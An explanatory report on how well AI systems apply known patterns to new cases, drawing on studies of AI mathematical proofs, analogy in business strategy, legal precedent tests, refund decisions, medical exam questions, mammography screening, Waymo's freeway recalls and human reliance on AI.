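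People search too, and Gowers's list of ordinary ways to find an example includes trying the standard ones in turn and picking one at random. The difference is one of degree, and he suggests measuring it by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem, a few hints might nearly be enough: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the number fields grow while keeping the primes small. He suspects the best human proof of a closely related result would need more hints.

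Gowers also said he would change his mind if he saw a proof whose method surprises mathematicians, is hard to find by accident, and seems natural in hindsight. The Riemann proof came three months later and surely meets the first two conditions. People can't judge whether it meets the third until they understand it.

### Uncounted failures and hidden precedents

Wood warns that one success like the unit distance proof doesn't show how often announced AI proofs have turned out to be wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best results from AI working alone have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If a company reports only the successes, outsiders can't calculate how often its system fails.

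A few projects publish both their successes and their failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians describe trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. These are 2025 results on problems the researchers chose, so they don't show how often a 2026 model would solve a famous conjecture.

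Human mathematicians rarely publish their failures either. We know about Tsimerman's attempt at a counterexample only because a model later succeeded. One success shows that AI can do something, but not that it does so reliably, which is what someone relying on a system needs to know.

Gowers points out that when a model seems to have a deep idea, nobody can be sure it didn't find a similar argument in its training data, which companies don't publish and which is far too large to search by hand. Experts traced the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier papers, several of which the model's write-up didn't cite. Wood notes that we would assume a human author who didn't cite those papers had never seen them, but a model has in some sense read everything. In May 2026, Castelvecchi judged in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still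 mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature.

A discovery that borrows from earlier work is still a discovery, and most human proofs also rely on other people's theorems. The ingredients of the unit distance proof had been in print for years and may have been in the training data. The solution wasn't in the training data, though, and many excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem without combining those ingredients.

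The precedent problem matters more for judging how far a model leapt, and there are ways to reduce it. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so a model can't have seen the solutions. Gowers suggests withholding part of the mathematical literature from weaker models and seeing which problems they can still solve. He would also like developers to penalise models in training for exploring too many dead ends, which might produce a more human style of research.

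### What a checker makes possible

A system that is right once in a thousand attempts can be very useful in mathematics if a program discards the 999 wrong answers, but it is nearly useless if nobody can tell which answer is right. The user of an unchecked system typically receives one answer, so it matters how often the first answer is right, and none of the famous proofs measures this.

A proof checker also protects people from being persuaded by incorrect proofs. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince mathematicians that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Persuasion doesn't affect Lean's check, but someone still has to make sure that the statement it checked is the one people care about. Rubinstein's verification therefore includes an explanation of why the formal theorems correspond to the Riemann hypothesis.

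Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI, considers the Riemann proof an alarming sign, but even he limits his prediction to what can be tested. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This includes much of AI research itself, but not decisions whose results arrive years later or never become clear.

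It also leaves out part of mathematics. The organisers of First Proof consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do this. No program checks whether a line of research is promising. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro in the summer of 2026, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly said it had reduced his question to a narrower one, and he became less impressed after this had happened five times without obvious progress.

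## Tests of analogy in business, legal and medical decisions

Gowers could discard GPT-5.6 Pro's weak suggestions by thinking them through, but a company may act on an analogy for years before learning that it was wrong. Kodak successfully modelled its film business on Gillette's razors and blades, but then treated digital images as if they were film and never recovered. Blockbuster thought Netflix's business was much like its own DVD distribution. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) cite both failures in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* and warn that knowing many analogies may even hurt someone who can't choose well among them.

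The drone manufacturer that wants to charge by the flight hour could make the same kind of mistake by copying the razor seller and expecting to profit from maintenance and spare parts. The analogy is attractive because much of it fits.

### Two stories and two business problems

Sen and colleagues tested how well people and language models choose between analogies by giving them two stories and then a business problem that only one story fitted. One story was the tumour puzzle, including its solution of converging rays. It fitted a problem about a city factory with supply difficulties, where the solution was also to split something up and bring it back together at the destination.

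The other story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survive to be counted. Dolphins have a reputation for pushing drowning swimmers to shore, but nobody hears from any swimmers they push out to sea. This story matched a problem about a company's human resources (HR) pilot study.

The 199 participants were students at a French business school. They read and summarised both stories, then had six minutes each to solve one of the problems. Just under half were told, as a hint, that one of the stories could help, but not which one. Eight language models went through the same steps. Each model tried each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

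With the hint, 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 solved the HR problem. The reasoning models generally solved 60 to 80 percent with the hint, and Grok 3 mini solved every one. Most of the other models did much worse on the factory problem, even with the hint.

The students also did worse than those in a 1983 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, where half solved the tumour problem after a hint. Sen and colleagues suggest that having to choose between two stories made the task harder. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice.

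A solution counted as correct if it contained the right causal pattern, whether or not the solver had taken it from a story. The researchers also asked people and models which stories they had used.

### Counting missed and false analogies

The table shows what the 107 students without a hint said about the story of the rays.

| | Used the ray story | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory problem (the story fits) | 3 | 45 |
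| HR problem (the story does not fit) | 4 | 55 |

Precision is the share of proposed analogies that are right. Seven students used the story and three of them were right to, so precision was 3/7, or 43 percent. Recall is the share of right analogies that people propose. The story would have helped 48 students and three of those students used it, so recall was 3/48, or 6 percent.

The students did better with the dolphin story. Thirteen used it, all on the right problem, so precision was 100 percent. Since 59 students had that problem, recall was 22 percent. With both stories, students missed good analogies far more often than they proposed bad ones. But the precision figures are based on 20 uses in all, and more than half of the uses of the ray story were wrong.

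With the hint, the students' precision was 70 to 75 percent and their recall 20 to 40 percent. Nearly all the models reached a recall of about 100 percent, but their precision varied. Sen and colleagues conclude that models are good at finding analogies and people are good at rejecting false ones, so a company could have a model propose analogies and a manager choose among them.

The evidence that the models are good at finding valid analogies is weaker than it looks. Without the hint, recall was near zero for every model except Google's Gemma 3. The models found nearly all the valid analogies only after being told that one of two stories would help. With that hint, a model can also get high recall by using a story on every problem. Suppose it uses the ray story on ten factory problems and ten HR problems, and the story fits only one of the two kinds. Its recall is 100 percent because it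 never misses a case where the story fits, but half of its uses are wrong. Sen and colleagues suspect that the models took the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy.

The human advantage in precision may not last either. With the hint, precision among the reasoning models rose from zero to as much as 90 percent. The study's three reasoning models, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were all small 2025 systems, and the others included GPT-4 from 2023. The students were also novices in strategy. Nobody has run the same experiment with experienced executives and the models of late 2026, so it is unclear which group would now be better at rejecting a bad match.

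### Wrong analogies that hold together

Sen and colleagues also read the answers in which a model had applied the wrong story. Some of these mistakes came from surface similarity. For example, the ray story mentions targeted beams, and some answers to the HR problem recommended targeted training programmes.

The reasoning models more often made a different mistake. They inferred that a company should replace its single training programme with a separate one for each department, because the doctor replaces one strong ray with several weaker ones. This argument is coherent and might be good advice, but it misses the flaw in the pilot study, whose results leave out the cases that would have changed the conclusion.

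Gick and Holyoak's students made a similar mistake when they spread the ray treatment out over time. In both cases the solver carried over a relation that was really in the story but didn't solve the problem. A manager can probably spot a recommendation based on a shared word. To check the argument about departments, though, the manager would have to know what was wrong with the pilot study, and would then have little need for the analogy.

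Sen and colleagues propose a division of labour that depends on managers reliably filtering a model's suggestions, but they did not test whether managers can do this. A persuasive explanation could make the filtering harder.

### Following and distinguishing a precedent

Lawyers have formal ways of arguing about whether an analogy holds. A court follows a precedent when the new case resembles the old one in the respects that mattered to the ruling, and distinguishes the precedent when it finds a difference important enough to justify another result.

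*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) gives two short cases about trade secrets. Company B sued a former employee for taking its secrets and lost because it had no security measures. Company A is now suing one of its former employees. It also had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement, but its employee knew the information was confidential.

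The employee's lawyer will ask the court to follow the ruling against Company B. Company A's lawyer will reply that this employee had notice that the information was secret, and that nothing in the earlier case supported such a claim. The waiver is another difference between the cases, but it makes Company A's claim even weaker than the one Company B lost.

A difference can also be unimportant. If Company B's employee had learned some other way that the information was secret, the defence could point out that the company had lost anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore call a distinction significant only if it supports a point that nothing in the other case supports.

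The tests used artificial pairs of cases, each written as a list of coded facts, with 253 pairs for each of three tasks. Every model could list all the differences that might count against the precedent. When asked about a single difference and given a chart of how facts support legal claims, GPT-5 judged the difference's role correctly 92 percent of the time. But when asked for all the significant distinctions in a pair, GPT-5 gave exactly the right list only 23 percent of the time. The best model, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, did so 34 percent of the time.

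Small errors adding up don't fully explain this drop. If a pair has four differences and a model gets each one right 92 percent of the time, it should get all four right about 72 percent of the time. GPT-5 apparently had trouble keeping track of several comparisons at once. The researchers could see how this happens in one answer by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which treated a minor difference as decisive because it missed another fact in the precedent that supported the same point.

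The scoring was strict, since one wrong item made the whole list wrong. The right answers came from formal rules, and no lawyers took the test. A low score shows that the models applied those rules unreliably, which is a little different from giving bad advice about a real case.

### Judges and models on altered cases

The models look much better in experiments with full case files. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did.

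The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but had no significant effect on the judges' decisions. The judges were influenced by whether the file portrayed the defendant as remorseful, which was supposed to be legally irrelevant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, much more often than the judges did.

This experiment varied the precedent but kept the main facts the same. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then varied the facts too, using a more ordinary case. A passenger is badly injured in a car accident and sues the driver, a friend. Kansas law limits her damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska law allows the full $750,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

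The answer depends on which state's court hears the case. A Wyoming court uses the law of the place where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends lived. The researchers varied the court, the location of the accident and which friend seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

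| Decision-maker | Followed the law as the designers defined it (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 |
| 61 federal judges | 52 |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it was right in every South Dakota version and wrong in every Wyoming version. This suggests that it applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's own rule. The 2025 news coverage warned about this kind of failure, in which an AI misses how the law applies to a slightly different case. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not fail in this way on these altered facts.

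The judges' low score does not mean that they were wrong nearly half the time, because South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections to a state. In one of the state's precedents, a South Dakotan fell from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri, and the court applied South Dakota law. One side's lawyers argued that such precedents were distinguishable because they involved events spread over several states, whereas this accident and its injuries occurred in one.

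One judge accepted a similar argument. The car, the accident and the medical treatment all had links to Kansas, so the judge considered the friends' shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran aren't sure this was a mistake. The judges may also have been trying to avoid the limit on damages. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, while the designers' reading of the law required it in 46 percent. Legal realists would say that the law sometimes improves through such departures.

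GPT-5's perfect score shows that it applied the designers' reading consistently. The designers counted every departure from precedent as an error, so the test did not measure whether GPT-5 would recognise a case where a court should depart from precedent.

GPT-5 scored 100 percent on the accident case and 23 percent on the lists of significant distinctions, and differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. In the accident case, it chose between two answers after lawyers for both sides had picked out and argued over the relevant precedents. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it had to sort through the differences itself and get all of them right. A lawyer using AI for research often faces the second kind of task, and she may also have to find the precedent.

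Any such test has to include changes that should affect the decision as well as changes that shouldn't. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score for consistency by always giving the same answer. For *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a set of 8,000 short cases in Chinese criminal law on this principle. For example, the verdict should depend on whether the defendant acted intentionally, but not on his wealth. They found that existing models often reacted to irrelevant details and confused neighbouring offences, such as theft and fraud.

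Results improved when one AI agent argued for the prosecution, another argued for the defence, and a logic program then checked whether the facts met the conditions in the statute. The logic program's role resembles that of a proof checker in mathematics. But it works from facts that a language model has extracted from the case, so it can't check whether the model described them correctly.

### How similar cases influence a refund decision

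Companies also have precedents in their records of past decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how these records affect newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models had to approve or deny requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments under written policies. The researchers chose close calls and showed the models each one alongside three almost identical past cases.

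One refund request concerns a holiday flat where the hot water runs out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. When it was also given three weaker complaints marked as denied, it never approved the refund. When the researchers marked the same three complaints as approved, it approved the refund every time.

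The researchers then removed the recorded decisions to measure the effect of the past cases' facts alone. The table shows both effects in percentage points. A positive number in the middle column means a model followed the recorded decisions. A negative number in the last column means a model approved fewer requests after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial.

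| Model | Effect of marking past cases "approve" instead of "deny" | Effect of showing strong instead of weak past cases, with no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

For Opus, Terra and Sol, the effects in the middle column are too small to distinguish from zero, so the largest models seem to have mostly overcome the tendency to copy old decisions. But the facts affected every model, and in the opposite direction from what an analogy would suggest. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest having no running water at all, when a close resemblance to a strong case should have made the request look stronger.

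The same guest's chance of a refund depended on which other complaints happened to appear alongside the request, even though the written policy stayed the same. A model might reasonably infer from several severe cases that the policy is meant for severe problems, but the past cases didn't include the company's decisions, so they contained no information about how it applied the policy.

The effect may be much smaller for clear-cut requests, since the researchers chose requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways. The people who judged the requests for comparison didn't see the past cases, so people might be just as easily influenced. A company can check its own system by showing it the same request with different past cases and seeing whether the decision changes.

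### Exam questions without the right answer

The best-known altered problems in medicine change the answer options and keep the patient's case the same. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Someone who understands why the original answer was right should be able to see that the other options are wrong.

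All six models tested became less accurate. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, compared with 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

These drops probably reflect both weak reasoning and the format of the test. A model can do well on an ordinary question by choosing the option that fits best, but on an altered one it has to reject every treatment or diagnosis listed, including some that may be nearly right. Exams also seldom use "none of the other answers" as the correct option, so a model could identify the right treatment and still avoid that wording.

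Two more tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the same questions without answer choices, to see whether the model can name the right treatment. They could also add "none of the other answers" while keeping the correct answer among the choices, to see how the new wording affects the model's choice. If a model passed both tests but still failed the altered questions, the format would be a more likely cause than a lack of medical knowledge.

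The six models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The reasoning models' scores dropped less, which suggests that newer systems would also lose less, but only a retest could confirm this. The questions also don't test analogy directly, because each lacks a second patient for comparison. A medical test closer to distinguishing a legal precedent would use two patients with nearly the same symptoms and one difference that changes the treatment.

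### Working out what else would change

After choosing an analogy, a decision-maker must work out its consequences. The drone manufacturer would need to consider how charging by the hour would affect its cash flow, its repair staff and the way clients treat the drones. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this ability with WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different.

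The questions have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the explanations. The score is the average of two measures. The first is the percentage of causal links that the answer supports. The second is how well the answer covers a list of points written for that question, including the main mechanisms, the limits on what could happen and the uncertainties. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3.

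The same models scored between 77 and 93 percent on two older hypothetical-reasoning tests with fixed answers. On WhatIfBench, their weaker answers usually stayed on topic but skipped steps between a cause and its supposed effect. Among GPT-5.5's weak answers, 49 percent had such gaps and 15 percent departed from the changed premise. All the models were better at supporting causal links on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones, which are closer to most business and legal decisions.

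It's hard to know what a score of 64.6 means, because the researchers didn't score any human answers. Some of the required points go beyond the question. One question was what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. A model explained the likely effects on the war and on women's rights, but lost marks for not explaining how the policy could have come about. The score also measures whether the explanation supports its own causal claims, not whether those claims are true.

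GPT-5.4 did the scoring, which might have favoured OpenAI's models. When the researchers repeated it with Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking stayed the same and GPT-5.5's score rose slightly. The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence about which of these models explains consequences most fully, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Which error is more likely now?

In business, when someone has supplied the relevant cases, accepting a persuasive false analogy now looks like a more likely error than missing the right one. The reasoning models in the Strategy Science experiment used the right story almost every time they had a hint, and their wrong answers usually came with a coherent argument. In law, GPT-5 noticed every difference between two cases but often misjudged which ones mattered. The accident case suggests another possible error, following a precedent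 too faithfully, although lawyers can disagree about whether that is an error. The altered medical exam questions don't provide evidence either way.

Missed analogies may still be the bigger problem when nobody supplies the source. Without a hint, almost all the models missed the useful story, even though they had just summarised it. These models are old, and the unit distance proof shows that a 2026 system can find a distant source by itself, at least in mathematics. But OpenAI chose that result from an unknown number of attempts, and a manager or lawyer may ask an AI system only once.

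False analogies are also easier to notice than missed ones. A failed investment leaves losses that somebody has to explain, but if a company never thinks of a useful comparison, such as Rolls-Royce, nobody records the omission. Reports of AI mistakes will therefore tend to undercount missed analogies. To measure them, researchers need problems with a useful comparison that they already know but don't mention to the model.

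Which error matters more depends on the decision. Sen and colleagues suggest accepting more false leads in a fast-moving crisis, where missing a useful idea could do serious harm, and demanding higher precision before a large investment that the company can't undo. A lawyer might reasonably want both, since reading ten irrelevant precedents to find one that helps does little harm, but basing her case on the wrong one could do a lot.

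## Reliance on deployed AI when a case is unfamiliar

Some AI systems already affect so many people that even their rare mistakes happen regularly. Two with unusually good records are software that helps read mammograms in Sweden and the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in American cities. Both do well on average over many real cases, but both sometimes encounter unfamiliar cases, which differ from past ones in a way that changes the right decision. Neither system is a language model or draws analogies between distant fields.

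### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial called MASAI compared this with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the trial's software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, two read the high-risk scans, and the software also supported their decisions.

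Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening correctly cleared about 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups, and that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI support.

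The same paper gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Together with the percentages, these imply about 1.6 and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.6) ≈ 80%  and  5.0 / (5.0 + 1.8) ≈ 74%

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until a later screening. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

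The cancers that radiologists miss are harder for the software to detect too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at screening. But in the Swedish trial, a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest score. Under that rule, more than half of these interval cancers would have had one human reader instead of two.

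A risk score doesn't measure how unfamiliar a case is, so a cancer that looks unlike any the software has learned to find may get a low score and therefore less human attention than it would have had without the software. The trial's average suggests that this loss is smaller than the gain on other cancers, which is a good reason to use the system, but a radiologist can't tell from the average which low scores to doubt.

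### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77), or about 182 crashes over that distance instead of 1,023.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, an American insurance institute that studies road safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. There were 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

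Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists 13 cases of its cars driving into roadworks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted its freeway service, and in June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards.

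On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it on November 11. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

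The crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo compares its cars only with people driving on surface streets, not freeways. A crash count also leaves out cases where a car drives at speed past a road crew and hits nobody. Even if each of the 13 incidents had injured someone, the total would have risen only from about 182 to 195, and Waymo would still have had a far better record than human drivers.

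Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is the right way to judge the cars' overall safety, but a crash rate for city streets doesn't show how often a car will recognise a closed freeway lane. To work that out, a regulator needs to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly, and neither the crash data nor the recall filing gives those numbers.

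The incidents also came in groups. Seven cars with the same software made the same mistake on one day, whereas when one tired driver misses a row of cones, the next driver usually sees them. A company that uses one model for all its decisions runs a similar risk, because the model may get the same unfamiliar case wrong every time until somebody notices.

#### Was it a failure of analogy?

The filing on the freeway incidents doesn't establish that AI can't apply what it knows to a new situation. Waymo said the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Entering a closed lane to avoid another hazard is an error in weighing risks, and failing to register the cones is an error in perception. Neither error necessarily involves comparing the scene with the wrong earlier one.

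Waymo's other recalls point to different faults, in which the cars detected something unusual but still responded wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but on faster roads they might slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that correctly stopped for a school bus but then set off again while its lights were still flashing.

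Engineers could test these explanations by replaying the scene in simulation with one detail changed, much as Lewis and Mitchell did with their alphabets. If the car stays out of the closed lane once the other hazard is gone, the problem was probably priorities. If it stays out only when the cones are larger or brighter, the problem was probably perception. A single video isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a competent human driver might make the same mistake once. A new set of closures in November, after a software update meant to solve the problem, is much stronger evidence of a lasting weakness.

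### Who should decide 100 claims?

A system that makes fewer errors can still be the worse choice. In an invented example, an insurer has 100 claims, 95 routine and 5 unfamiliar. The AI gets 1 percent of routine claims and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones wrong, while the insurer's staff get 4 percent and 10 percent wrong. An error costs 1 unit on a routine claim and 20 units on an unfamiliar one. On average, the AI would make about 2 errors costing 21 units in total, and the staff would make about 4 errors costing 14 units.

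Counting errors alone, the AI wins easily. It makes 1.95 mistakes per 100 claims (0.95 routine and 1 unfamiliar), while the staff make 4.3. The order reverses when the insurer counts costs:

AI: 95 × 0.01 × 1 + 5 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.95 + 20 = 20.95

Staff: 95 × 0.04 × 1 + 5 × 0.10 × 20 = 3.8 + 10 = 13.8

The insurer could also let the AI decide the routine claims and send the unfamiliar ones to its staff.

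| Who decides | Expected cost per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 20.95 |
| Staff decide everything | 13.8 |
| Staff get every unfamiliar claim, AI the rest | 10.95 |
| Staff get half the unfamiliar claims, AI the rest | 15.95 |

Dividing the work between the AI and the insurer's staff is the best arrangement if somebody can tell which claims are unfamiliar. If half of the unfamiliar claims go unrecognised, dividing the work costs more than leaving the AI out. The insurer has to recognise about 72 percent of them to break even with using only its own staff.

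False alarms matter much less here. Sending a routine claim to a person by mistake adds 0.03 to the expected cost, because staff are 3 percentage points more likely to get it wrong. Leaving an unfamiliar claim with the AI adds 2. Ignoring staff pay, the insurer could therefore accept more than 60 false alarms to catch one more unfamiliar claim, but in practice staff time would limit it to far fewer.

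Full delegation can win too. If the AI gets f percent of unfamiliar claims wrong, its total cost is simply 0.95 + f.

| AI's error rate on unfamiliar claims | Cost if AI decides everything | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.95 | Divide the work, if staff get most unfamiliar claims |
| 12% | 12.95 | Divide the work, though AI alone now beats staff alone |
| 10% | 10.95 | AI alone, level with a perfect division |
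| 5% | 5.95 | AI alone |

The AI becomes cheaper than the staff working alone when its error rate on unfamiliar claims falls to 12.85 percent, and below 10 percent there is no longer any reason to send those claims to a person. The comparison also depends on how much each kind of error costs. At the original error rates, the AI would already be cheaper if an unfamiliar error cost less than 5.7 times as much as a routine one.

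An insurer can measure the AI's error rate on routine claims within weeks, but the rate on unfamiliar claims is harder to measure because such claims are rare by definition. Four mistakes in 20 unfamiliar claims would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. At some rates in that range, the AI should decide every claim, while at others it should decide none of the unfamiliar ones. A newer model may also have a quite different error rate, so the insurer would have to measure again after every upgrade.

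### Where people expect AI to succeed

People mostly see what a system gets right or wrong and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. The guesses were regular enough for a program to predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

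A stronger model can make more serious mistakes than a weaker one because people trust it with more questions. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 10 easy questions, and it gets them all right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with 50 questions, and it gets 45 right. Although the stronger model is far more capable, it has made five serious mistakes and the weaker one has made none.

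People misjudge what AI can do because they base their guesses on experience with other people. A person who can solve hard equations can nearly always do simple sums. Someone who had watched GPT-5.4 solve almost every scrambled-alphabet problem would probably not have expected it to fail at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

People can also rely on AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people take an AI's failure at something easy for humans as strong evidence that it is bad in general. A video of a Waymo driving past a row of cones leaves that impression, and someone who stops using robotaxis because of it may go back to a more dangerous way of getting around.

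The way a model writes also affects these judgements. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People judged better when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

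All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people aren't necessarily better at predicting the ones that remain, and may be worse because they have fewer failures to learn from.

### When people and AI decide together

Keeping a person involved does not always give better results than the person or the AI would achieve alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with effects measured as standardised differences (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23.

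Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

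A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so when they disagreed with the AI they were usually wrong. By the same reasoning, the insurer's staff in the example above would probably improve the AI's decisions on unfamiliar claims but worsen some of its decisions on routine ones, which is an argument against having them review every claim.

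The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved language models of the kind people use now. Later studies have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with ordinary reference works scored 74, a difference that could be chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

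The Swedish mammography trial is more encouraging, because radiologists with AI clearly found more cancers. But the trial had no group whose scans were read by AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than the software would have by itself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the evidence for AI helping doctors strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software marks a spot in an image for the doctor to check, but a doctor can't check a diagnosis built from a long case history that way.

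As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI does better than the person who is supposed to correct it. Human review will then be useful only on unfamiliar cases, and only if people are better than the AI at those.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Testing a system on altered versions of a case is the best-supported precaution. Testing GPT-4.1 on eight versions of the Kansas car accident showed that it failed to account for which state's court was hearing the case, a fault that a test on only one version could have missed. An organisation can run the same kind of test on its own past decisions.

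Such a test covers only the changes that somebody thought of. By June, Waymo had changed its software in response to 13 known incidents in construction zones, but in November its cars entered another closure. A passing score is good evidence about cases like those in the test, but an unfamiliar case is likely to be one that nobody included.

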